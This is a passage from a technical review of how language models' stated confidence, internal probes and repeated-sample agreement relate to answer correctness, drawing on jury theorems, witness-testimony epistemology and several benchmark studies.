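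The rank correlation between stated confidence and the decision to answer was −0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. So for these small models, stated confidence did not measure readiness to answer either. It was near the maximum so often that it could hardly vary with anything else.

### Asking about confidence in a different way

Ghosh and colleagues also had the models choose from five confidence labels, from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA". The labels had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the numbers and 0.247 with the decision to answer. Before running the study, they had set 0.60 as the minimum correlation for treating the three formats as measures of the same thing.

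On 842 questions, the confidence labels, converted to probabilities, had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than agreement among ten samples (0.033 against 0.068). But the separation term of their Brier score was half as large (0.032 against 0.064). Their ECE was low largely because the probabilities stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%.

A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in an answer that appears as their own earlier reply with their confidence in the same answer written by the user. Kim and Kang, reviewing such work, note that a chat model is more confident when the answer is its own. When they supplied answers without saying who had written them, stated confidence depended on how a correct answer was written, barely separated correct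 answers from plausible wrong ones, and favoured the models' own mistakes.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to particular components inside a model, which suggests that wording doesn't explain all of it. In Qwen2.5-3B, a search using one confidence question identified the ten most important components, and searches using three rewordings each found six to eight of the same ten. Something fairly stable in the model seems to raise its stated confidence, although the size of the effect varied about threefold between wordings.

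Kim and Kang's results also cast some doubt on token-level confidence, the alternative that sceptics prefer. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. For the same answers, token-level confidence had an AUROC of 0.568 when measured after a bare question, but 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. In eight of the 20 combinations, the choice of prompt clearly reversed which score was better. Kumaran measured token probabilities at the point where the model chose its option, which is closer to the second method. The contrast between informative token probabilities and uninformative ratings might therefore be weaker under another protocol.

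Calibration and AUROC can both look good for a score that ignores the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues show this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) by simulating 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. One score gives every answer to a question the same confidence, which is the exact chance of answering that question correctly. It has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, yet it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

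Xia and colleagues propose three further checks for methods of measuring a model's confidence. Confidence in an answer should stay the same when the prompt is reworded or the answer is rephrased, and it should change when the answer's meaning changes. They tested five methods on nine models and found that those with good calibration or ranking often failed at least one check.

### Six models and three handwritten answers

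*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives a small example with six current models. Three people, aged 17, 28 and 45, answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The models had to match each text to its writer's age and gender, and state their confidence.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
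| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

The first two columns come from the basic version of the task, and the correlations combine results from four versions. Squaring the correlations shows that correctness accounted for at most 7.5% of the variation in any model's confidence. Confidence differed far more between models, and the most accurate model was less confident than the least accurate one. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy, but its confidence on a particular text did not indicate whether it had matched that text correctly.

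Lee presents this as a case study of three texts on one topic, and it can't support much broader conclusions. The texts also don't fit the usual link between style and age, since the 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer. A model that had learned that formal writing usually comes from adults would be confident and wrong here, even if its confidence were well calibrated on ordinary writing. Because each model was given the same three texts repeatedly, a single persistent mistake could produce a negative correlation.

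### Information that the number leaves out

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, accept that stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness, but argue that the model's activations contain better information. They studied versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts, and trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rates. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

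The weights of the two probes point in almost perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of success separately from the confidence it states.

A low cosine is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give correlated readings. If one probe reads only feature A and another reads only feature B, their weights are perpendicular, but their readings rise and fall together when A and B do. Miao and Ungar compared larger sets of directions and found them about as far apart as random sets, but this doesn't rule out correlated readings either.

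Miao and Ungar also compared two prompts. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also asked for a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem must therefore have caused the change.

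Miao and Ungar then used one signal to correct the other. The first probe estimated the model's chance of success, and a program pushed the activations along the confidence direction by the amount that should make the model state that figure. On competition mathematics problems, this greatly reduced the calibration error:

| | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
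| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The steered figure is accurate because of the probe, which Miao and Ungar trained on marked answers. A developer could print the probe's estimate directly without changing the model's wording. The probe also works before the model answers, so, like P(IK), it may mainly detect how hard the question is. Ghosh and colleagues found reason to suspect this in a related task, using probes to predict from the question whether a model's answers would disagree. At the earliest layer where the probes worked, a simple classifier using only the question's words did as well or better in 9 of 11 comparisons on factual recall.

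### The reply that better questions recover the signal

Defenders of stated confidence can also use much of this evidence. If the number depends on how the model is asked, some ways of asking should work better than others. Xiong and colleagues tested one candidate, Tian and colleagues' request for several guesses, on GPT-3.5. Across five question sets, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.652 with this prompt, compared with 0.564 when the model reasoned step by step and gave one answer. For GPT-4, asking about the answer in a fresh conversation gave the most consistent gains. Kim and Kang's average of 0.702, from open models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, is also well above chance. Kumaran agrees that stated confidence carries some information about correctness.

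Xiong and colleagues combined sample agreement with stated confidence by weighting each of GPT-4's repeated answers by the confidence the model gave it. The AUROC rose on five of six question sets but fell from 0.844 to 0.410 on GSM8K, so the average over all six stayed at 0.669.

Stated confidence contains some information about correctness, but recovering it takes some work. Xiong and colleagues found no prompt that was best for every model and question set, and even with the better prompts, GPT-4's stated confidence only weakly separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

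## The conditions under which agreement is evidence of correctness

In most of the experiments so far, answers that a model repeated were right more often than answers that varied, but the link ranged from strong to barely detectable. Theory that predates language models explains much of this range. Mathematicians had asked when to trust a majority of jurors, and philosophers had asked when agreement among witnesses supports what they say.

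### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. His jury theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is competence: each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. The second is independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number $n$ of voters, the majority is then right with probability

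$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If voters choose independently between two answers and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters, $n$, and approaches 1. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near 60% as the group grows, which is a majority. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time for the same group sizes.

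Independence is hard to satisfy. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same testimony, and if the main witness lies convincingly, most of them will be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that common causes like this usually correlate votes even when no voter influences another. Similarly, two language models trained on the same web pages can make the same mistakes.

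One can restore independence by considering only cases with the same evidence. But when that evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails. The encyclopedia calls this a "fundamental tension" between the two assumptions. It also gives a more modest theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, in which jurors only have to be competent more often than they are incompetent. As the group grows, the accuracy of its majority vote then approaches the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share in which it favours neither side.

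### What more samples reveal

Repeated samples from one language model are independent for a given question, because the program draws each answer with fresh random numbers. But the samples share a model, a wording and a temperature, which together fix the probability of every answer. The most probable answer is correct for some questions and wrong for others.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on 80 of them and 40% of the time on the other 20.

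| Expected accuracy of the majority answer | 1 sample | 11 samples | 101 samples | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 questions that favour the truth | 60% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| 20 questions that favour a mistake | 40% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| All 100 questions | 56% | 65% | 79% | 80% |

Voting helps overall, but it makes the answers to the 20 questions worse. With enough samples, a vote finds the model's most probable answer. One can even guarantee that the vote has found it, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether that answer is true. On every question here, the samples eventually split about 60 to 40, so someone who sees only the samples can't tell the 80 questions where the vote is right from the 20 where it is wrong.

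With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most probable answer.

### Agreement among witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable, because liars have so many false stories to choose from that they would rarely pick the same one. The argument for trusting a model's repeated answers is essentially the same. But Lewis also required each report to have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that agreement among independent witnesses could establish a claim even if none of their reports had any credibility of its own.

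Probability theory favours Lewis. Let $t$ be the chance that a witness reports a claim if it is true, and $f$ the chance that the witness reports it if it is false. If the reports are independent once we fix whether the claim is true, then after $n$ matching reports

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{t}{f}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose John has a 10% chance of being the thief before anyone testifies, and that $t = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$. One witness who names John raises the chance to 25%, two raise it to 50% and three to 75%. But if $t$ and $f$ are equal, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 10% however many witnesses agree.

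Agreement among witnesses is evidence for a claim only if hearing one witness already makes the claim more probable, as *Against Coherence*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Erik Olsson's book, explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* credits the first argument for this condition to Michael Huemer (1997) and a more general proof to Olsson's earlier work (2002).

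Philosophers still dispute what the proof shows. Huemer later rejected the definitions of independence and credibility behind it, and found alternatives under which agreement can support a claim even when single reports don't. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) examines whether the result carries over to a theory of coherence based on explanation instead of probability. The probabilistic version seems the relevant one for estimating the chance that an answer is right.

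Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that, even when witnesses are independent and individually credible, no measure of how well their reports fit together guarantees that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true. They constructed two sets of three claims where the more probable set depends on how reliable the witnesses are. So comparing two sets of reports requires knowing something about the witnesses as well as the reports.

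The number of possible answers also matters. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which a less plausible report can warrant more confidence once several independent witnesses give it. Suppose each witness knows the thief half the time and otherwise names a suspect at random. With two equally likely suspects, one report is right 75% of the time and two matching reports are right 90% of the time. With 100 suspects, one report is right only 50.5% of the time, but two matching reports are right 99% of the time, because two guessers would almost never pick the same person. Agreement on an open question should therefore be stronger evidence than agreement on a multiple-choice one.

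That advantage disappears if the guesses aren't random. Suppose every witness who doesn't know the thief names James, because he looks guilty. If two witnesses name James, the chance that he did it is only about 4%. Each witness is as knowledgeable as before, and the reports are still independent in the sense that the proof requires, but $f$ for James has risen from 0.005 to 0.5.

Repeated samples from one model also fail the independence condition. Suppose that, for 75% of questions of a certain kind, a model gives the right answer every time, and for each of the rest it gives the same wrong answer every time. A single sample is right 75% of the time, and fifty matching samples are right no more often. Repeated sampling does show how concentrated the model's answers are. This is useful if more concentrated answers have been right more often on similar questions, which has to be checked.

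### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a standard way to discount votes that are right or wrong together. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if vote $k$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, let each vote be right with probability $p$, and let every pair of votes have correlation $r$. The variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)r\bigr]$$

Independent votes would have the same variance if there were only

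$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

of them. The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same cluster often give similar answers. Both *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derive it for repeated attempts by language models. Fifty votes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth $50/25.5$, or about 2, independent ones. More votes hardly help, because $K_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$.

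For samples from one model, the correlation comes from differences between questions. If $s$ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly and $\bar s$ is its average over questions, then two samples have a covariance of $\text{Var}(s)$ and

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\bar s(1-\bar s)}$$

On a single question, $s$ is fixed, so the correlation is zero. Across a whole test, the correlation is large if the model nearly always succeeds on some questions and nearly always fails on others.

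It is tempting to conclude that 50 votes with a correlation of 0.5 are about as accurate as two independent voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses an approximation of this kind for majority accuracy:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p - 1/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/K_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.6$ and $K_{\text{eff}} = 1.96$, it gives 61%. But *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number of votes doesn't determine how much a majority gains. The example there has every voter copy a single common vote with some probability and vote independently otherwise. The following table compares that arrangement, with a copying probability of one half, to two others. All of them have two options and an average accuracy of 60%, and a coin toss breaks ties.

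| | Correlation $r$ | Accuracy of one vote | Accuracy of a majority of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 0 | 60% | 92% |
| All copy one vote half the time | 0.5 | 60% | 76% |
| 95% accurate on half the questions, 25% on the rest | 0.51 | 60% | 50% |

The last two rows have the same effective number of votes, about 2, but voting raises accuracy by 16 points in one and lowers it by 10 in the other. Repeated samples from one model are more like the last row. $K_{\text{eff}}$ is a good guide to how precisely the votes estimate an average, but predicting whether a majority will be right requires knowing on how many questions the right answer is the most common one.

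It also matters whether researchers correlate the votes or the errors. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their outputs had a correlation of about 0.52, which corresponds to 1.6 effective votes. But five perfect judges would count as a single vote by this calculation, because they would always agree, so the figure mixes shared knowledge with shared bias.

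*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this problem by computing the correlation separately for items with correct and incorrect responses. With all items pooled, two models that reason by default appeared much more correlated than the others, but the difference vanished when the items were separated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures the correlation between errors directly, by comparing nine models from seven families with the majority label of 100 human annotators. As its title indicates, using different models doesn't by itself make their errors independent.

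### When agreement equals accuracy

Under one condition, the level of agreement does reveal how often a model is right. Let $p_a$ be the share of samples that give answer $a$ to a question, and suppose that every answer's chance of being right equals its share. A randomly drawn sample gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$ and is then right with probability $p_a$, so its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_a p_a \times p_a = \sum_a p_a^2$$

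Two independent samples both give answer $a$ with probability $p_a^2$, so the same sum is the chance that they agree. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two samples match 54% of the time, as in the earlier example, and a single sample is right 54% of the time too. (The majority answer is right 70% of the time, which is its share.)

Measuring agreement means comparing a model's answer with a second sample from the same model instead of with the truth. Anyone who reads agreement as accuracy is therefore assuming that the model is calibrated, in the sense that the truth is distributed like the model's own answers.

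Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found this equality between disagreement and error in image classifiers. They trained the same type of network twice on the same labelled pictures, changing only the random starting point or the order of the pictures. Two networks that are each wrong on a third of new pictures could in principle disagree on anywhere from none to two thirds of them. In one experiment, networks with different starting points were wrong on 33.7% of new pictures and disagreed on 30.7%. When the training pictures differed as well, the networks were wrong on 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%. Measuring the disagreement required no labels for the new pictures.

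Earlier work by Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had shown that the networks' disagreement rate is higher than their error rate on many pictures and lower on many others. These differences roughly cancel, so the two rates are about equal on average. The pictures therefore can't all be either so easy that every network gets them right or so hard that they all guess at random, because disagreement would then equal error on every picture.

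Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two random networks disagree equals the networks' average error rate if the networks are calibrated as a group. Among all the pictures that a share $q$ of the networks label "cat" and the rest label "dog", two random networks disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Calibration means that a share $q$ of these pictures are cats, which a random network gets wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining $1-q$ are dogs, which it gets wrong with probability $q$. The total error rate is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues note that the result also holds for two answers drawn from one calibrated model, so it applies to repeated sampling from a language model.

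Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. They describe the agreement rate as the accuracy that a model predicts for itself. If a model gives A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, two answers agree 68% of the time. But if A is correct in 70% of such cases and B in the other 30%, the model's answers are right 38% of the time. Checking the prediction requires measuring calibration, which takes the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary, and with those labels one could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that calibration may be a safe assumption when new data resemble the training data.

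Kirsch and Gal also note that calibration of the top answer isn't enough to make the agreement rate match accuracy. In the example with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, suppose the top answer is right exactly 70% of the time and, when it is wrong, none of the model's other answers is right either. A random sample is then right 49% of the time, but two samples agree 54% of the time. This could easily happen on open questions, where the right answer may not appear in any sample.

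Kirsch and Gal then tested 25 image networks, both on pictures like the training data and on a set that included pictures from another source. Calibration got worse as they included pictures on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the second set. Good calibration on easy, familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on hard or unfamiliar ones. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and Kirsch and Gal conclude that the calibration measures don't explain this pattern. Disagreement may thus be a useful warning even where one can't read it as an error rate.

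### Shared misconceptions

As a model improves, repeated errors can make up a larger share of the errors that remain, and checking whether its answers agree doesn't reveal these. Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each. It answers 60 correctly every time. On 25 it gives a different wrong answer each time, and on the remaining 15 it gives the same wrong answer every time, repeating a common misconception. Developers then improve the model so that it answers 80 correctly every time and makes scattered errors on only 5, but it still repeats the same 15 misconceptions. Repeated errors have gone from 15 of its 40 errors to 15 of 20.

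| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 60 | 80 |
| Questions with matching answers | 75 | 95 |
| Share of matching answers that are right | 80% | 84% |
| Errors among the matching answers | 15 of 40 | 15 of 20 |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The second model is better by most standards, since it is right more often and the answers it repeats are also more likely to be right. But agreement has become a worse test for errors, because three quarters of them now come with perfect agreement. Agreement also exceeds accuracy by 15 points in both versions, so anyone who treated the two as equal would overestimate the second model's accuracy as 95% instead of 80%.

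The outcome depends on which errors the improvement removes. If the developers had corrected the 15 misconceptions instead of the 25 scattered errors, every matching answer would be right. The less favourable pattern, in which scattered errors are removed and misconceptions remain, is plausible because Althoubi found that wrong answers matched more often when a model reasoned at length.

Someone who reviews only the questions on which the samples differ would review 25 answers before the improvement and 5 after it, and would miss the same 15 errors both times.

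## How often models agree on a wrong answer

The number of errors such a reviewer misses depends on how many wrong answers the model repeats every time it is asked. Published counts differ widely, partly because researchers test different models on different questions and count different things.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a strict definition of a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5, and compared the meanings with the same mutual-entailment test that semantic entropy uses. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if the other 15 all meant the same, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

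They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. This matches the less favourable version of the invented example above, in which improvement mostly removes scattered errors and leaves the repeated ones.

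Like sample agreement, the count depends on the temperature. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model gives a one-token wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20%. Fifteen samples will all give the wrong answer 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the model gives the wrong answer 94% of the time, and fifteen samples will all give it 40% of the time.

Mistakes in the answer key could also keep the count steady. If the key is wrong and a model gives the right answer every time, the grader will mark it wrong every time. Larger models should consistently give the right answer to such questions at least as often as small ones. Tan and colleagues found only one disagreement with human annotation in 300 grades, but that comparison mainly tests the grader, not the key.

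They then tested how well several scores detect each kind of error. For each of four models, they used two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other.

| AUROC, range over four models and two question sets | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
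| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy does badly on self-consistent errors almost by definition. If every wrong answer has an entropy of 0, and so does a share $u$ of the right answers, the AUROC is $u/2$, which can't exceed 0.5. The few slightly higher values probably arose because some of these errors varied a little in the samples used to compute entropy. The drop for the probes is more informative, because a probe doesn't compare samples. Inside the model, self-consistent errors evidently resemble right answers more than other errors do, although the probes still did much better than chance.

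### High agreement on hard questions

Ding's audit used two sets of harder questions. GPQA Diamond has four-option science questions, and AIME has problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three students in a graduate course put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times per question at temperature 1, producing 265,000 answers. The correlation between agreement and correctness was generally lower on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME (0.31 to 0.59), as expected when there are fewer possible answers.

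Even at high agreement, many GPQA answers were wrong:

| GPQA Diamond | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong majority answers among those |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (three groups of runs) | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's, but on the same questions they were right slightly less often (48% against 52%). Many of its errors also recurred across students. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1's samples for every student who asked had at least 80% agreement, but at most 30% were right.

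The 48% and 28% figures come from different models, and only the smaller model wrote out its reasoning, so either difference could contribute to the gap. For GPT-4.1 mini, writing out the reasoning lowered the error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. The audit doesn't report this comparison for the full GPT-4.1.

Some of the agreement depended more on an option's position than on its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions into two new random orders and sampled another 50 answers for each. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all the orders for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for only 35%. Both models also avoided option D, which was the most common answer about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

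Ding also put 48 GPQA questions to three Claude models, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Ding takes this as a sign that the most self-consistent model is again not the most reliable. But Sonnet's lead in accuracy, 63% to 58%, amounts to about two questions, and Ding couldn't control the temperature.

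The main audit has several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding repeated part of it on 48 questions with logged model versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82%), and both were right 48% of the time. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. None of the GPT-4.1 models is a reasoning model, so their 48% accuracy is weak evidence of how current models behave when they reason at length.

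### How much a fixed preference explains

Fifty samples may agree on a wrong answer simply because the model strongly prefers it on that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the wrong agreement in Ding's data such a preference would explain. A "run" here is one batch of samples on one question. For each run with a wrong majority answer, they used the other runs on that question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and kept the simulated runs that a wrong answer won. The explained share is

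$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated wrong runs}}{\text{average agreement in real wrong runs}}$$

If real wrong runs average 75% agreement and simulated ones 60%, $\phi$ is 0.8.

For the GPT-4.1 models, $\phi$ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues then collected their own samples from five open Qwen and Gemma models, always with the same prompt and temperature. For these models, $\phi$ was between 1.00 and 1.06 on both sets of questions. Their simulations suggest that values above 1 come from estimating the preferences from only a few runs.

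Separate samples from GPT-4.1 are independent once the model, prompt and temperature are fixed. A fixed protocol should therefore produce a value near 1, and a lower value suggests that something changed between runs. An obvious possibility is that the students used different prompts. Each prompt might produce high agreement on a different answer, as with the two wordings of the Canberra question. An estimate that pools the prompts would split the votes, so simulated runs would agree less than real ones.

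The group sizes fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 mini without written reasoning had about seven runs per question, while the other combinations had about two and a half. It also had the lowest $\phi$ on both GPQA and AIME, as expected if pooling more prompts blurs the estimate more. Zhang and colleagues report that letting the preferences vary from run to run more than accounts for the gap on AIME.

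They don't claim to know the cause. The data can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the protocol, because all the GPT-4.1 results come from the students' varied runs and all the open-model results come from the fixed protocol. Running GPT-4.1 with one prompt and a logged temperature would separate the two effects.

The instability between runs may matter more to a user than its cause. When Zhang and colleagues paired runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same question, the winning answers differed in 40% of the GPQA pairs and 82% of the AIME pairs. On GPQA, the winning answer changed 17% of the time even when at least 98% of the samples had agreed.

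### Reasoning models on a law school test

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five answers per question from reasoning models on the admission test for American law schools. On the official April 2025 test of 77 questions, the six strongest models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of questions. Ku reports that the few errors these models made appeared in all five samples, and concludes that the errors are "deterministic and resistant to sampling-based correction".

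Ku's own results are less clear-cut. On the 77 questions, the six models gave 17 wrong first answers between them, and a majority vote over the five samples corrected five of those. It couldn't have done so if every sample had repeated the error. A larger set of 1,037 older questions shows this better (the first column follows from the accuracies Ku reports):

| | Wrong first answers | Corrected by the vote | Right first answers lost |
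|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 11 | 7 |

The vote corrected 40% of the wrong first answers overall and nearly two thirds of GPT-5's. Ku calls the gains negligible, however, because none reaches two percentage points.

Agreement was also a very good sign that GPT-5 was right. Its five answers matched on about 962 questions, and even if all ten errors that remained after the vote were among them, a unanimous answer was right 99% of the time. This is mostly because GPT-5 was right on nearly every question, so the same level of agreement from GPT-4.1 on GPQA would deserve far less trust.

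The stronger models also depended little on the order of the options. Shuffling the options changed whether their answers were right on 0.5% to 6.2% of the older questions, compared with 25% to 30% for two small models.

### Votes that lower accuracy

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared majority voting with a single sample on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, using two small open models and 64 samples per question. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

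Voting over many samples can do worse than a single sample on most questions and still do better overall. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time on three questions, where its most common answer is wrong, and 50% of the time on two others, where its most common answer is right. A single sample is right 32% of the time on average. A vote over many samples gets the first three questions wrong and the other two right, so it is right 40% of the time.

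Bahuguna's percentages also include trivial losses, such as a fall from 2% to 0%. The largest losses were 46 or 47 points. A few questions gained 66 points or more, so the average rose.

Agreement was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. In the group with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing and worse than in its own low-agreement group. Bahuguna does not explain this. One possible cause is a bias toward certain answer letters, as in Ding's shuffling test. A model that defaults to the same letter on questions it can't answer will be consistent on them but right only about a quarter of the time. Repeating the test with the options in different orders would check this.

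Checking for agreement did reduce computation. One rule was to accept the leading answer if at least six of eight samples gave it, and otherwise to take a vote over 64 samples. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting over 64, and it used only 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked the options that could plausibly lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the model chose the same option in every sample. Without reference material, the score averaged 94.9 for right answers and 87.8 for the harmful wrong ones. In a subset of eight models, voting over repeated samples raised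 average accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.0%.

### Whether a second model helps

If one model keeps repeating a mistake, asking a second model helps only if the second tends to make different mistakes. Two results seem to conflict on whether models do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from 71 models to compare their errors on four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs among 349 models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers, architectures and sizes.

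Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

These percentages count different things. Kim and colleagues leave out every question that either model answered correctly. Tan and colleagues keep all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right, and count a match only if Llama also repeats the error consistently. For two models A and B, their figure is a product:

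$$\Pr(\text{B wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{same error} \mid \text{B wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{B repeats it} \mid \text{same error})$$

where all three probabilities concern questions on which A repeats an error. If they were 40%, 60% and 40% (invented values), the product would be 9.6%. The same two models could therefore produce both 60% and 9.6%. In practice the middle factor was probably below 60% for Tan and colleagues, because their questions had no listed options and so left more ways to be wrong.

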